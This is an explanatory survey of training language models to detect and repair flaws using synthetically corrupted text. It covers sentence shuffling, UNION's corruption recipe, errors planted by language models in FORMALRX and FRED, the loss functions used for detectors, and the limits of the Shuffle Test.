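# Training language models to critique and repair their own outputs with synthetically corrupted samples

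## The training problem and its terms

Training on synthetically corrupted samples is a way to teach a language model to find and repair flaws in text. Someone deliberately damages a sound text, for instance by shuffling its sentences or replacing a true detail with a false one, and records the changes. The model then trains on both copies and, depending on the task, learns to detect the flaw, describe it, undo it, or prefer the original. The hope is that the model will then do the same with its own mistakes.

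### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given all the tokens before it. To generate text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … over all its tokens. This process never changes earlier tokens, so a wrong number in the first line stays there, and later tokens build on it unless the model happens to write a correction.

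The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples, each with a prompt and a response to imitate. It makes the example responses more probable by minimising the sum of −log p over the tokens of each response. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries this way. They left the source passage and the summary out of the sum, so that the model learned to produce only the critique. They note that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no human labeler would have written.

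Reinforcement learning does not use example responses. The model generates its own response, a grader assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The data are on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the current version of the model. This matters a lot for error repair because the model trains on errors it actually makes, rather than on errors someone else chose, as in fine-tuning on corrupted text.

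### Four abilities under one name

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using language models to refine a language model's response at the time of use. This often has three stages: a first response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The term covers four different abilities: detecting that a text has a flaw, saying what the flaw is, repairing it, and not making it in the first place.

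> Mara left her keys at the office. She found her front door locked. She walked back to the office. The guard let her in. She was home with the keys by nine.

Here is a shuffled version, in which the last sentence has moved to second place:

> Mara left her keys at the office. She was home with the keys by nine. She found her front door locked. She walked back to the office. The guard let her in.

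And here is a version with one sentence substituted:

> Mara left her keys at the office. She found her front door locked. She walked back to the office. The guard turned her away. She was home with the keys by nine.

| Ability | Shuffled version | Substituted version |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | "Flawed", at sentence 2 | "Flawed", at sentence 4 |
| Describing | "Mara is home with her keys before she has gone back for them." | "The guard turns Mara away, yet she comes home with the keys." |
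| Repairing | Sentence 2 goes back to the end | "The guard let her in" returns |
| Not making the error | A story, written from scratch, in which Mara fetches the keys before she comes home with them | A story, written from scratch, in which Mara gets into the office before she has the keys |

The last ability takes no damaged text as input and can be observed only when the model writes. A detector is a model trained in the first task, whether it judges the whole text or points to a place in it. A critic describes in words what is wrong, a reviser turns a flawed text into a better one, and a generator writes the initial text. One network can fill all these roles; Saunders and colleagues trained theirs jointly on answering, judging, criticising and refining. Usage in the literature varies. The "critic" in *LM-Critic* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2021) only labels text as good or bad, so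 it is a detector in these terms.

### One ability without the next

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect flaws that it did not describe. The model wrote two summaries, and they selected the better one either by the model's own yes-or-no score for flaws or by how severe people judged the model's critique of each summary to be. Selecting by the score gave better results, by a margin that did not shrink with model size, which suggests that the models detected flaws their critiques left out. They also offer a less favourable explanation, that the detector may have learned to recognise individual labelers by their writing style and predict whose summaries tend to have faults. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, selecting by critique worked better than selecting by the score.

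A model can also have a description of an error and fail to act on it. In the same experiments, the larger models improved their summaries by revising them in response to a critique. The small models did not, though they also wrote worse critiques. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for newer models in mathematics, with GPT-5.2 scoring 77.2 for explaining why a step needed to change and 34.7 for its suggested fix overall. That result deserves little weight because, for nine of the eleven models compared, the overall score equals 0.45 times the explanation score to within rounding. This would happen if all nine had scored zero on everything else, and a fault in the scoring would explain it at least as well as a shared inability.

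There is better evidence that models can repair an error when they don't have to find it themselves. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked five models to identify the first wrong step, if there was one, in solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to tasks such as sorting words. The best model, GPT-4, answered correctly 52.87% of the time. Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake and had it rewrite the solution from that step on. Depending on the task, between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. These are old models, but newer ones also have difficulty finding errors. In the test by Kuang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each located about half of the first errors, though GPT-4o produced the answer key, so some of the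 apparent misses may be mistakes in the key. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still treats finding the error as the limiting factor, based on the 2023 result.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, ran a small study of older models on their own wrong solutions to school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Haiku may have corrected more errors than it recognised because, as Li plausibly suggests, a model that solves a problem again sometimes gets it right without recognising that its first attempt was wrong. GPT-3.5's high detection rate calls for caution because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that judged every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

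Models can also repair an error without describing it. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in that working. In 55% to 78% of school word problems, models in the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error uncorrected to the end of their working and then gave the right answer. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%. The silent recoveries persisted on new problems, which is evidence against memorisation, and also when Phan and colleagues hid the original question from the model. Models rarely recovered silently from errors they had made unprompted.

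Much work on self-correction starts from the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. GPT-3.5's results in Li's study are consistent with this, since it rejected most of the wrong solutions it had just written. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes models that solve word problems well and yet struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution. Kuang and colleagues found an extreme gap in GPT-5.2, which scored 99% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 49.3% at judging whether a worked solution was correct, no better than chance. All eleven models scored between 44% and 57% on that task. Such similar scores from models of very different strength give as much reason to doubt the labels as the models.

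### What a corruption supplies

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found no reliable case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They identified feedback as the bottleneck and found that fine-tuning on large amounts of data could overcome it. Such data is hard to get. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people go through each of 1,200 solutions to mark the first mistake. Saunders and colleagues needed tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and judgements, collected over several rounds. Phan and colleagues planted errors partly because ordinary output contains few cases in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it.

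A corruption avoids most of this expense. It is a rule, a model or a person that turns a sound text into a flawed one, with a record of what changed. Since the original was sound, nobody has to annotate the new version as flawed. The record gives the location of the flaw ("sentence 5 moved to position 2"), and the original serves as the finished repair. Exact locations are useful. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer errors when they worked from their own guesses about where the error was than when they had no hint.

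A planted error is a flaw that a corruption puts into a text, whereas an own error is one that the model in training makes when it generates text. A negative sample is any text used in training as an example of what is wrong or worse. The two damaged Mara passages are negative samples with planted errors, but a bad answer from the model itself can also be a negative sample. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Corrupting an answer creates such a pair, with the original as the chosen answer and the corrupted version as the rejected one.

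Shuffling sentences provides an almost unlimited supply of corrupted samples. Five sentences have 120 possible orders, so the Mara passage alone yields 119 shuffled copies. However, the automatic label can be wrong. If "The guard let her in" moves to second place and the other sentences stay in order, Mara lives in a building with a guard, gets as far as her own front door, and goes back for her keys. This version makes sense but is still labeled as flawed.

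The use of deliberately corrupted text predates large language models. In 2005 Barzilay and Lapata introduced the entity grid, a table of which sentences in a text mention which people and things, as a way to measure coherence. *What's in a Summary?* (2021) describes it as common practice to train a model to rank a text's grid above the grid of the same text with its sentences shuffled. *Document Context Language Models* (2015) skipped that training and checked whether a language model gave the original document a higher probability than the shuffled one. Denoising pretraining teaches a network to reconstruct a text from a version with pieces missing or out of order. In grammar correction, researchers corrupted good sentences by rule to obtain pairs of bad and good ones, which Yasunaga and colleagues describe as easy to produce but unrealistic. Saunders and colleagues were later among the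 first to train critics that write in sentences. They trained on critiques written by people and used planted errors in a test, for which labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers who saw the model's critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers who did not.

The method assumes that a model trained to critique and repair planted errors will also get better at handling its own. Researchers have doubted this almost since the method was introduced. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) observes that a document with shuffled sentences does not resemble incoherent text written by a person. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the training examples differ from those the model meets in use. A model whose typical error is to give a character an unexplained spare key halfway through a story may gain little from practice on misplaced sentences.

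Training can also go wrong when the model learns a shortcut, a surface feature that separates good from bad training samples but is not the quality the model is meant to learn. In 96 of the 119 shuffled Mara passages, a "she" or "her" comes before the name. A detector would catch about four-fifths of the negative samples from this cue alone, without following the story. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) distinguishes a model that recognises incoherence from one that recognises the marks of shuffling.

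Whose text contains an error can affect how well a model corrects it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply.

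## How the corrupted samples are made

The oldest method, which also takes the fewest resources, is to have a program apply rules without regard to meaning. The table shows the common rules applied to the Mara passage.

| Corruption | Resulting text | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mara left her keys at the office. She found her front door locked. She walked back to the office. The guard let her in. She was home with the keys by nine. | Nothing |
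| Full shuffle | The guard let her in. She found her front door locked. She was home with the keys by nine. Mara left her keys at the office. She walked back to the office. | The order of events, and the link from "she" to Mara |
| Block shuffle | She walked back to the office. The guard let her in. She was home with the keys by nine. Mara left her keys at the office. She found her front door locked. | The overall order, while each block still reads well |
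| Adjacent swap | Mara left her keys at the office. She walked back to the office. She found her front door locked. … | Cause and effect: she goes back before she finds the door locked |
| Sentence from another text | … She walked back to the office. The soup needed more salt. She was home with the keys by nine. | The topic, and the step in which she gets in |
| Word substitution | … She found her front door unlocked. … | Her reason for going back |
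| Entity substitution | … She walked back to the library. … | Agreement about where the keys are |
| Repetition | … She found her front door locked. The guard let her in. … | Economy, and the event that the repeat displaced |
| Negation change | … The guard did not let her in. She was home with the keys by nine. | Logical consistency |

Reordering sentences can disrupt a text's overall order, the joins between neighbouring sentences, or both. A five-sentence text has ten pairs of sentences and four joins. Swapping sentences 2 and 3 reverses one pair but changes three joins. The block shuffle in the table reverses six pairs but creates only one new join, where "by nine" meets "Mara left her keys". A detector that compared only neighbouring sentences could find the error only at that join. A full shuffle disrupts both the order and the joins, on average reversing half the pairs and preserving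 fewer than one of the original joins.

Changing a single word can make two sentences incompatible while leaving each plausible by itself, whereas inserting a sentence from another text usually changes the subject. This kind of error exists only relative to other text. For example, if a story mentions an office twice and a program replaces one mention with "library", the two sentences may conflict. If it replaces both, the story is as sound as before, and the change is an error only when compared with a source that names the place.

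Which quality a corruption lowers also depends on the task. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) provides 34 corruption templates for six tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue, and matches them to 18 qualities that people rate. It pairs reordered sentences with a summary's flow, and negation with a translation's adequacy, meaning whether it conveys everything in the reference. It treats repeated phrases as a repetition fault in dialogue, but as a data coverage fault in text generated from a database. In existing human ratings, most pairs of qualities correlated only weakly or moderately, so a corruption that lowers one quality may not affect the others.

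### UNION's recipe

To choose the corruptions for *UNION*, Guan and Huang (2020) first studied the faults in stories written by models. They collected 381 bad stories from generators of the time, such as a fine-tuned GPT-2, and had seven annotators mark the faults in each. Of these stories, 67.5% had conflicting logic (wrong causal or temporal relations), 56.2% had poor coherence (unrelated words or events within a reasonable plot), 50.4% had chaotic scenes and 44.1% had repeated plots. About three quarters had more than one of these faults, so Guan and Huang combined corruptions within a single sample.

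Their program makes each negative sample from a story written by a person, in three steps:

1. It draws how many techniques to use: one with a probability of 50%, two with 20%, three with 20%, or four with 10%.
2. It draws that many different techniques, with probabilities of 10% for repetition, 30% for substitution, 40% for reordering and 20% for negation change.
3. It applies all of them to the story.

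The program never draws the same technique twice for one story, so the techniques appear more often in the finished data than the probabilities in step 2 suggest. Reordering should affect about 63% of the negative samples, substitution 55%, negation change 44% and repetition 29%.

Repetition either doubles a run of one to four words or repeats a whole sentence and deletes the next one. Without that deletion, a detector could find these samples by counting sentences. Substitution either replaces a sentence with one from another story or replaces 15% of the keywords, which would be about two words of the Mara passage. A keyword is any word listed in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations between concepts. The program replaces each chosen keyword with an opposite from ConceptNet, such as "confirm" for "deny", or with a random keyword of the same part of speech if it finds no opposite.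 Reordering puts the sentences in random order, and negation change adds or removes "not" according to rules for different types of verb.

One of Guan and Huang's examples combines all four kinds of corruption (repetition, substitution, negation and reordering). In the original story, Ken goes jogging in crisp and cool weather, feels good and energetic, decides to jog longer than normal, and goes several extra miles. In the corrupted version, the weather is "crisp and cool and cool", Ken feels "bad and energetic", and he does not go the extra miles. The sentence about the extra miles also comes before his decision to jog longer.

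Guan and Huang retrained their detector, which also learned to restore the original story, leaving out one technique at a time. With all four techniques, the correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of 400 generated stories was 0.37. It fell to 0.23 without reordering and to between 0.31 and 0.33 without any one of the others. Leaving out repetition did the most harm on stories with repeated plots, where the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, though that comparison used only 43 stories. The results support matching corruptions to known faults, at least for the generators that Guan and Huang studied.

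### Errors written by a language model

A language model can often find the one assumption on which an argument depends and remove it, which a rule that works from word lists cannot do. A taxonomy, or list of defined error types, can guide the model's search. In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method for autoformalization, the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into a formal language, in this case Lean, whose software can check proofs. They wanted a model to diagnose errors in which a Lean statement is valid but differs in meaning from the original.

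They first reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some change the mathematical content, for example by replacing "for all" with "there exists". Others misstate the conditions under which a claim holds, for example by omitting the requirement that a number be positive. The remaining types come from how Lean works, such as its rule that subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If an error fits several types, a priority order determines its single label.

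The pipeline started from 17,825 pairs of matching statements, 10,346 from Lean's mathematical library and the rest from existing datasets. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the error types that could apply and wrote one corrupted Lean statement per type. This produced 70,832 candidates, about four per pair, each labeled with the error's type, its location, and an explanation. In one, a theorem about the product f · g became a theorem about the sum f + g.

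Wang and colleagues then ran every candidate through Lean and kept the 56,673 that compiled. This removed statements with broken syntax, which a model could have learned to reject without comparing meanings. Many statements failed because of outdated syntax or clashes with definitions already in the library, which had little to do with the planted errors. In a final check, Claude Sonnet 4 compared each surviving statement with its original and classified the error again. The 52,521 samples that passed became the negative half of the dataset, and the original pairs became the positive half.

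The planted errors were unevenly distributed across types. Missing premises accounted for 13.8% of them, while the rarest type had only 58 examples. This is partly because some errors fit only certain theorems. For example, an error that confuses two kinds of integration can't be planted in a theorem without an integral.

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) applied a similar method to answers about company finances. They started from answers that a source document supported and inserted six types of error: wrong times, numbers, entities and relations, statements that contradict the source, and statements that can't be verified from it. They tagged each change with both the original words and the new ones, which makes their record of the errors especially simple to use. In their example, they change a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008 and add a claim that the proceeds paid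 for "confidential environmental initiatives".

A program derives both sides of a training example from this one tagged passage. It makes the input by removing the tags and keeping the errors, and it makes the target by swapping the roles of the old and new words. The added sentence about environmental initiatives has no original to restore, so the target only marks it as unverifiable. The program can also catch some mistakes by the model that inserted the errors. It corrects a mislabelled type or a "change" that left the words identical, and it discards samples with broken tags or inconsistent content.

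The tags also let researchers count the errors of each type and the errors in each passage, though they still have to judge whether the mixture is right. In the larger of Tan and colleagues' two datasets, with 36,000 examples, 32.5% of the passages had no errors, which gives a model practice in leaving sound text alone. Wrong times made up 30.8% of the errors and wrong relations 7.7%.

### Whether the damaged text is really worse

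Some shuffled versions of the Mara passage still make sense, and substitution can also leave a text coherent. For example, UNION's rule for words without an opposite could replace "guard" with "janitor", and the story would still make sense. A detector trained on such samples learns to reject coherent text.

Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, found this problem when they tested GPT-2 on shuffled stories. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model assigns to a token, and averaged it over the text. When they shuffled all five sentences, the original had the lower surprisal in 86% of 1,871 stories. They then shuffled only the first four sentences and compared the surprisal of the last sentence after the original and shuffled orders. It was lower after the original order in 50% of cases, the same as chance.

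That score may not be due only to GPT-2 paying too little attention to order, because Beyer and colleagues read the shuffled stories and found some in which the last sentence still followed naturally. In one story, the narrator joins friends at a dance club, breaks a friend's toe, and is asked to stay home the next weekend. The shuffled version opens with that evening and then explains that the friends love dancing and always invite the narrator along, but the request to stay home still makes sense. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its scores are now of historical interest, but the finding about the stories applies to any model trained on them.

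Giving the job to a language model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues had experts assess whether Claude Sonnet 4 had chosen a suitable error type and successfully planted the error, and 78.3% of 240 judgements were positive. The experts also assessed the later check, in which the model reclassified the error and recorded its location and repair, and 86.2% of those judgements were positive. A separate inspection of 200 samples found the right error type in 98%, which may be higher because that inspection covered fewer things. The same model planted and checked the errors, so a misunderstanding of an error type could survive both steps.

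The most direct test is to ask people how much worse the damaged text is. Sai and colleagues collected these judgements for all their templates and found that the automatic scores disagreed with them for several templates. People can check only a small part of a training set with tens of thousands of samples, so the usual compromise is to filter the samples automatically and have people spot-check some of them.

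### Whether it is hard enough to detect

A sentence about soup in the middle of the Mara passage clearly makes the text worse, but a model can spot it from the vocabulary alone. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoUDA*, argue that most replacement sentences taken from other texts are too easy to spot, even when a program picks ones that share words with the original sentence. They instead trained a model to write the replacement. The model learned to reconstruct a missing sentence from the middle of a text, so that its output would be fluent and on topic.

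This created the opposite problem, because a good generator writes a sentence that fits, and the supposedly negative sample is then a sound text. Zhu and colleagues solved it with context truncation. They gave the model only the text before the gap or only the text after it. Given the first three sentences about Mara, the model might write "It was closed until Monday," which follows well from her walk to the office but conflicts with her being home with the keys by nine.

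The paper's example is a three-sentence news report about three cities bidding for the 2018 Winter Olympics, with the second sentence missing. The rule-based method inserted a sentence about South Koreans celebrating at a ski jump with fireworks and kimchi. Given the full context, the generator wrote that all three cities had submitted bids, which fits. Given only the first sentence, it wrote that the Olympic committee would meet on Wednesday to pick the host. This fits the first sentence but not the third, in which the committee has only just confirmed the applications.

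When Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on generated replacements without truncation, its correlation with human ratings was more than 20 points lower on a scale of 100. They also used UniEval, an automatic scorer, to remove samples that were still too easy, discarding those with a coherence score below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this left 10,889 of 15,000 samples. Raising the threshold helped up to 0.6, beyond which they had to weigh harder samples against the loss of training data. A high score can mean that the flaw is subtle or that there is no flaw, so such a filter alone cannot establish that the text is worse.

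They compared the two kinds of replacement on machine-written summaries that people had rated for coherence. A detector trained only on shuffled texts reached a correlation of 56.3 with those ratings. Adding replacements chosen by rule raised it to 56.6, while adding generated replacements raised it to 60.0. The gain from generated replacements is modest, but it suggests that the easier, rule-chosen ones added almost nothing to what the detector learned from shuffling.

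### Whether it resembles real output

A corrupted sample can contain a real, hard-to-find flaw that no model would produce. *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of UNION and similar methods, describing rule-made negatives as "quite far from machine-generated texts". For instance, UNION repeats words or sentences side by side, whereas better generators tend to repeat an idea several sentences later. A generator conditioned on the preceding text is also unlikely to insert a sentence on an unrelated subject.

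Ghazarian and colleagues instead damaged the plot of a story and let a model write the text. A plot here is a list of keywords for each sentence, such as "keys office", "door locked" and "guard let in". They changed plots in four ways: they reversed the logical order of events, placed contradictory concepts next to each other, repeated elements at different points, or inserted elements from elsewhere. They then gave the damaged plot to BART, a language model they had fine-tuned to turn plots into stories, which generated text to connect the elements. In one resulting story, every sentence is fluent, but the events no longer make sense together. Jenny has run out of fresh fish, takes her worms and a chair, and decides to play with them.

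Adversarial filtering made the set harder. A classifier learns to tell the negative samples from human-written stories, and a program replaces the negatives that the classifier recognises easily with others that it recognises less easily. This procedure kept three of the six damaged versions of each story.

Ghazarian and colleagues compared the kinds of negatives by training a detector of the same design on each and measuring how well its scores correlated with human ratings of plausibility.

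| Negative samples | Short stories | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence substitution | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Keyword substitution | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's mixture | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged plots with adversarial filtering | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The improvement on long stories is striking because the damaged plots supplied only about half as many training samples as UNION's mixture. The effect of the filtering is less certain, since the filtered set for short stories was twice the size of the unfiltered one. A detector could also learn to recognise machine prose instead of flaws, because all the sound stories in training came from people and all the flawed ones from BART. Half the test stories came from people and half from GPT-2, so if raters scored the human stories higher, such a detector would appear to agree with them.

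Guan and Huang had avoided machine-written negatives because of a related worry, that a detector would learn patterns specific to particular generators. Their results give this worry some support. A detector trained to separate human stories from generated ones had a correlation of only 0.04 with human ratings of generated short stories, compared with 0.37 for UNION. Ghazarian and colleagues could have tested for the shortcut by having BART write the sound stories too, from undamaged plots.

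A newer language model may be able to plant a plausible error while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared a dataset of errors planted by Claude Sonnet 4 with one they made by rule from the same pairs, for instance by changing constants or exponents. They trained a detector on each and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most of the flawed samples and raises few false alarms. The detector trained on Claude's errors scored 0.881, while the one trained on rule-made errors scored 0.100 and found only 5.3% of the flawed statements. But the test statements came from the same pipeline as the Claude dataset, which gave the detector trained on it a considerable advantage.

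The advantage nearly disappeared on errors that nobody had planted. On ConsistencyCheck, a collection of mismatches that experts had found in existing benchmarks, the detector scored 0.596, compared with 0.565 for Qwen3-8B before the training. On a second collection it scored 0.502, slightly below the untrained model's 0.507. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the planted errors, scored 0.740 on ConsistencyCheck. Part of the drop may come from the proportion of flawed statements, which was about three quarters in training but roughly a third in ConsistencyCheck. If the detector learned the higher error rate, it would raise too many false alarms on ConsistencyCheck even if the planted errors were realistic.

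## Training a model to detect corruption

### One score for the whole text

The simplest detector reads a text and returns one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is sound. Guan and Huang built UNION this way on top of BERT, a network from 2018 that reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. BERT turns a story into vectors (lists of numbers), and one of these, v, represents the story as a whole. A final layer with trained weights W and b converts v into the score:

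ŷ = sigmoid(Wv + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a story written by a person and 0 for a corrupted copy, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

Only one of the two terms applies to each story. The loss is largest when the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence. For an original story, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

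UNION's network is also trained to predict the original token at every position in the corrupted story. The average −log p of the correct tokens is added to the loss with a weight of 0.1. The network restores changed words better than changed sentences. Given "we had a great time. we had a great time.", it returned "we had a great time. we . .", detecting the repetition but not restoring the original sentence. Still, removing this task lowered the score's correlation with human ratings of short stories from 0.37 to 0.31.

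Each story's rating was the share of seven people who judged it reasonable. UNION's correlation with the ratings was also 0.37 on a second set of 200 longer stories. That is modest agreement, accounting for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings. The alternatives did worse. BLEURT, a scorer that Guan and Huang fine-tuned on a few hundred human ratings, reached 0.23 on the short stories and 0.22 on the longer ones. A score based on the probability GPT-2 assigned to each story reached 0.25 on the short stories and −0.07 on the longer ones.

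UNION was weakest on conflicting logic, the fault that Guan and Huang had found most often in generated stories. Its correlation was 0.46 on stories with that fault, compared with 0.69 for repeated plots and 0.67 for chaotic scenes, although each figure comes from 80 stories or fewer. UNION's performance also depended on the kind of story in the training data. A detector trained on the longer stories had a correlation of 0.20 on the short ones, and one trained on the short stories had 0.29 on the longer ones.

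Part of the difficulty is that the score estimates whether a program has corrupted a human-written story, and a story generated by GPT-2 is neither a human original nor a corrupted copy of one.

### A label for each sentence

A single score for a whole text doesn't show where the flaw is. In *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a detector that scores every sentence. They made a random number of sentence switches in news articles, then labeled each sentence 1 if it still followed its original predecessor and 0 if it didn't. The same cross-entropy loss is applied to each sentence, so a twenty-sentence article supplies about twenty labels instead of one.

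These labels show whether a sentence still follows the one that originally came before it, so a sentence can get a 0 without having been moved. If the last sentence of the Mara passage is moved to second place, "She was home with the keys by nine" gets a 0, but so does "She found her front door locked", because a different sentence now comes before it. The last two sentences get a 1. A detector meant to identify the misplaced sentence needs labels based on a record of which sentence was moved.

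Jie and colleagues used their detector to train a summariser, a network that picks sentences from an article, by rewarding selections that the detector scored as coherent. They let this reward change which sentences the summariser picked but not the vectors that represented them, because the network could otherwise have raised its score by altering the vectors instead of picking better sentences. The resulting summaries contained more sentences that were adjacent in the original article, and human judges also found them more coherent. The human judgement is the better evidence, because the detector had learned to recognise adjacent sentences.

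### Ranking the original above its copy

Cross-entropy places every text on one absolute scale. A ranking loss only requires the original to score higher than its corrupted copy. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model*, applied one to pairs of sentences:

L = max(0, η − f⁺ + f⁻)

Here f⁺ is the score for two sentences that are neighbours in the original, and f⁻ is the score for the first of them followed by a wrong sentence. The margin η, set to 5, is the amount by which f⁺ must exceed f⁻ for the loss to be zero. If the original pair scores 7 and the corrupted pair 4, the loss is 2. If the original pair scores 9 instead, the loss is zero and the detector learns nothing more from that example. A document's score is the average score of its neighbouring sentence pairs.

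Comparing a text only with a corrupted version of itself has the advantage that a dull or difficult original doesn't have to score as high as a good one. The disadvantage is that only the difference between scores can be interpreted, as Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*. To decide whether a single text is flawed, someone still has to choose a threshold using labeled examples.

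Cho and colleagues ranked each original against many negatives at once. Their loss compares the original's score with a weighted average of the negatives' scores x₁, x₂, …, where the weight of negative j is proportional to exp(λxⱼ). When λ = 0, this is the ordinary mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the highest negative score. They found that an intermediate λ made training faster and more stable. When they used the detector's scores as rewards for a text generator, they used the ordinary mean for comparison instead, because the highest-scoring negative might be a good text.

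### Why some negatives come only from the same document

Most of the negative examples that Cho and colleagues used combine text from two reviews. They split TripAdvisor and Yelp reviews into a first and a second part. For each review in a batch of B, they paired the first part with the second parts of the other B − 1 reviews, with shuffled versions of those parts, and with one shuffled version of its own second part. In a batch of 32, this gives 63 negatives, of which 62 contain text from another review. A detector could reject many of these because the two parts differ in subject, for example when the first describes a beach resort and the second an airport hotel.

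Xu and colleagues took the wrong sentence only from the same document, so that the model could not identify it by differences in topic, genre or style. Using pairs also keeps the number of possible negatives small. A paragraph of 12 sentences has about 479 million possible orders, but only 132 ordered pairs of sentences, 11 of which are true neighbours. Training on more than about a fifth of the available pairs brought little further improvement.

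The detector had to pick the original article over a shuffled copy. After training on *Wall Street Journal* articles, it was right 95.5% of the time on other articles from that newspaper, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. When Xu and colleagues then trained it on Wikipedia articles about people, it scored 88.8% on articles about plants, 89.5% on institutions, 81.3% on celestial bodies and 82.2% on the *Wall Street Journal*. An older detector that judged three sentences at a time averaged 64.4% on these four sets.

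This is good transfer, but the drop of 13 points on the *Wall Street Journal* suggests that the detector still learned some patterns specific to its training text. Xu and colleagues did not train the same detector on negatives from other documents, so it is unclear how much the choice of negatives contributed.

Some cues remain even when both sentences come from the same document. The Mara passage has 16 wrong pairs of sentences, and four of them put "Mara left her keys at the office" second. That sentence opens the passage, so it never comes second in a true pair, and a detector could learn to reject any pair whose second sentence introduces a person by name.

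Xu and colleagues also checked whether the detector's coherence scores were related to naturally occurring flaws. Wikipedia editors flag articles that need rewriting. Among articles of typical length, the flagged ones had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for the others. Among longer articles, the averages were 0.60 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Editors also use the flag for other style problems, so this is only indirect evidence that the detector recognises incoherence.

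### What the Shuffle Test measures

The Shuffle Test, in which a model has to pick the original text over a shuffled copy, was for years the most common test of coherence models. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* reports results for RoBERTa-large, a large pretrained network and later relative of BERT. After less than ten minutes of fine-tuning on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles, it picked the original 97.8% of the time, the highest score on record.

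The study concludes that the detector more likely succeeded by learning the signs of shuffling than by recognising incoherence. It cites earlier work in which detectors that improved at the Shuffle Test did not necessarily improve at ranking machine-written summaries. It therefore proposes giving the test only to models that have never trained on shuffled text. GPT2-medium, choosing the version to which it assigned the higher probability, scored 91.2% on the *Wall Street Journal* articles, close to the 93% of the best earlier system that had trained on the task.

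A harder version of the test shuffles blocks of consecutive sentences. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling blocks of five changes at most three of the 19 transitions between sentences.

| | Single sentences | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| People, *Wall Street Journal* | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT2-medium, *Wall Street Journal* | 95.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT2-medium, legal texts | 98.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT2-medium, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 53.8% |
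| GPT2-medium, average of the three | 94.5% | 77.9% |

People remained accurate on the larger blocks but took about 40% longer. GPT2-medium was little better than chance on the Reddit stories, which suggests that it had relied mainly on the joins between sentences. The fine-tuned RoBERTa was not run on the harder test, so these figures are not direct evidence of what it had learned. A current model might do far better than GPT-2, but the point about training still holds, because a more capable network can learn the traces that shuffling leaves at least as easily.

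### Next-sentence prediction

BERT's pretraining is an earlier example of negatives that were too easy. Besides filling in missing words, BERT learned to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in a document, a task called next-sentence prediction. In half the examples, the second passage was a random one from the training data. It was usually about a different subject, so the network could answer from the vocabulary alone.

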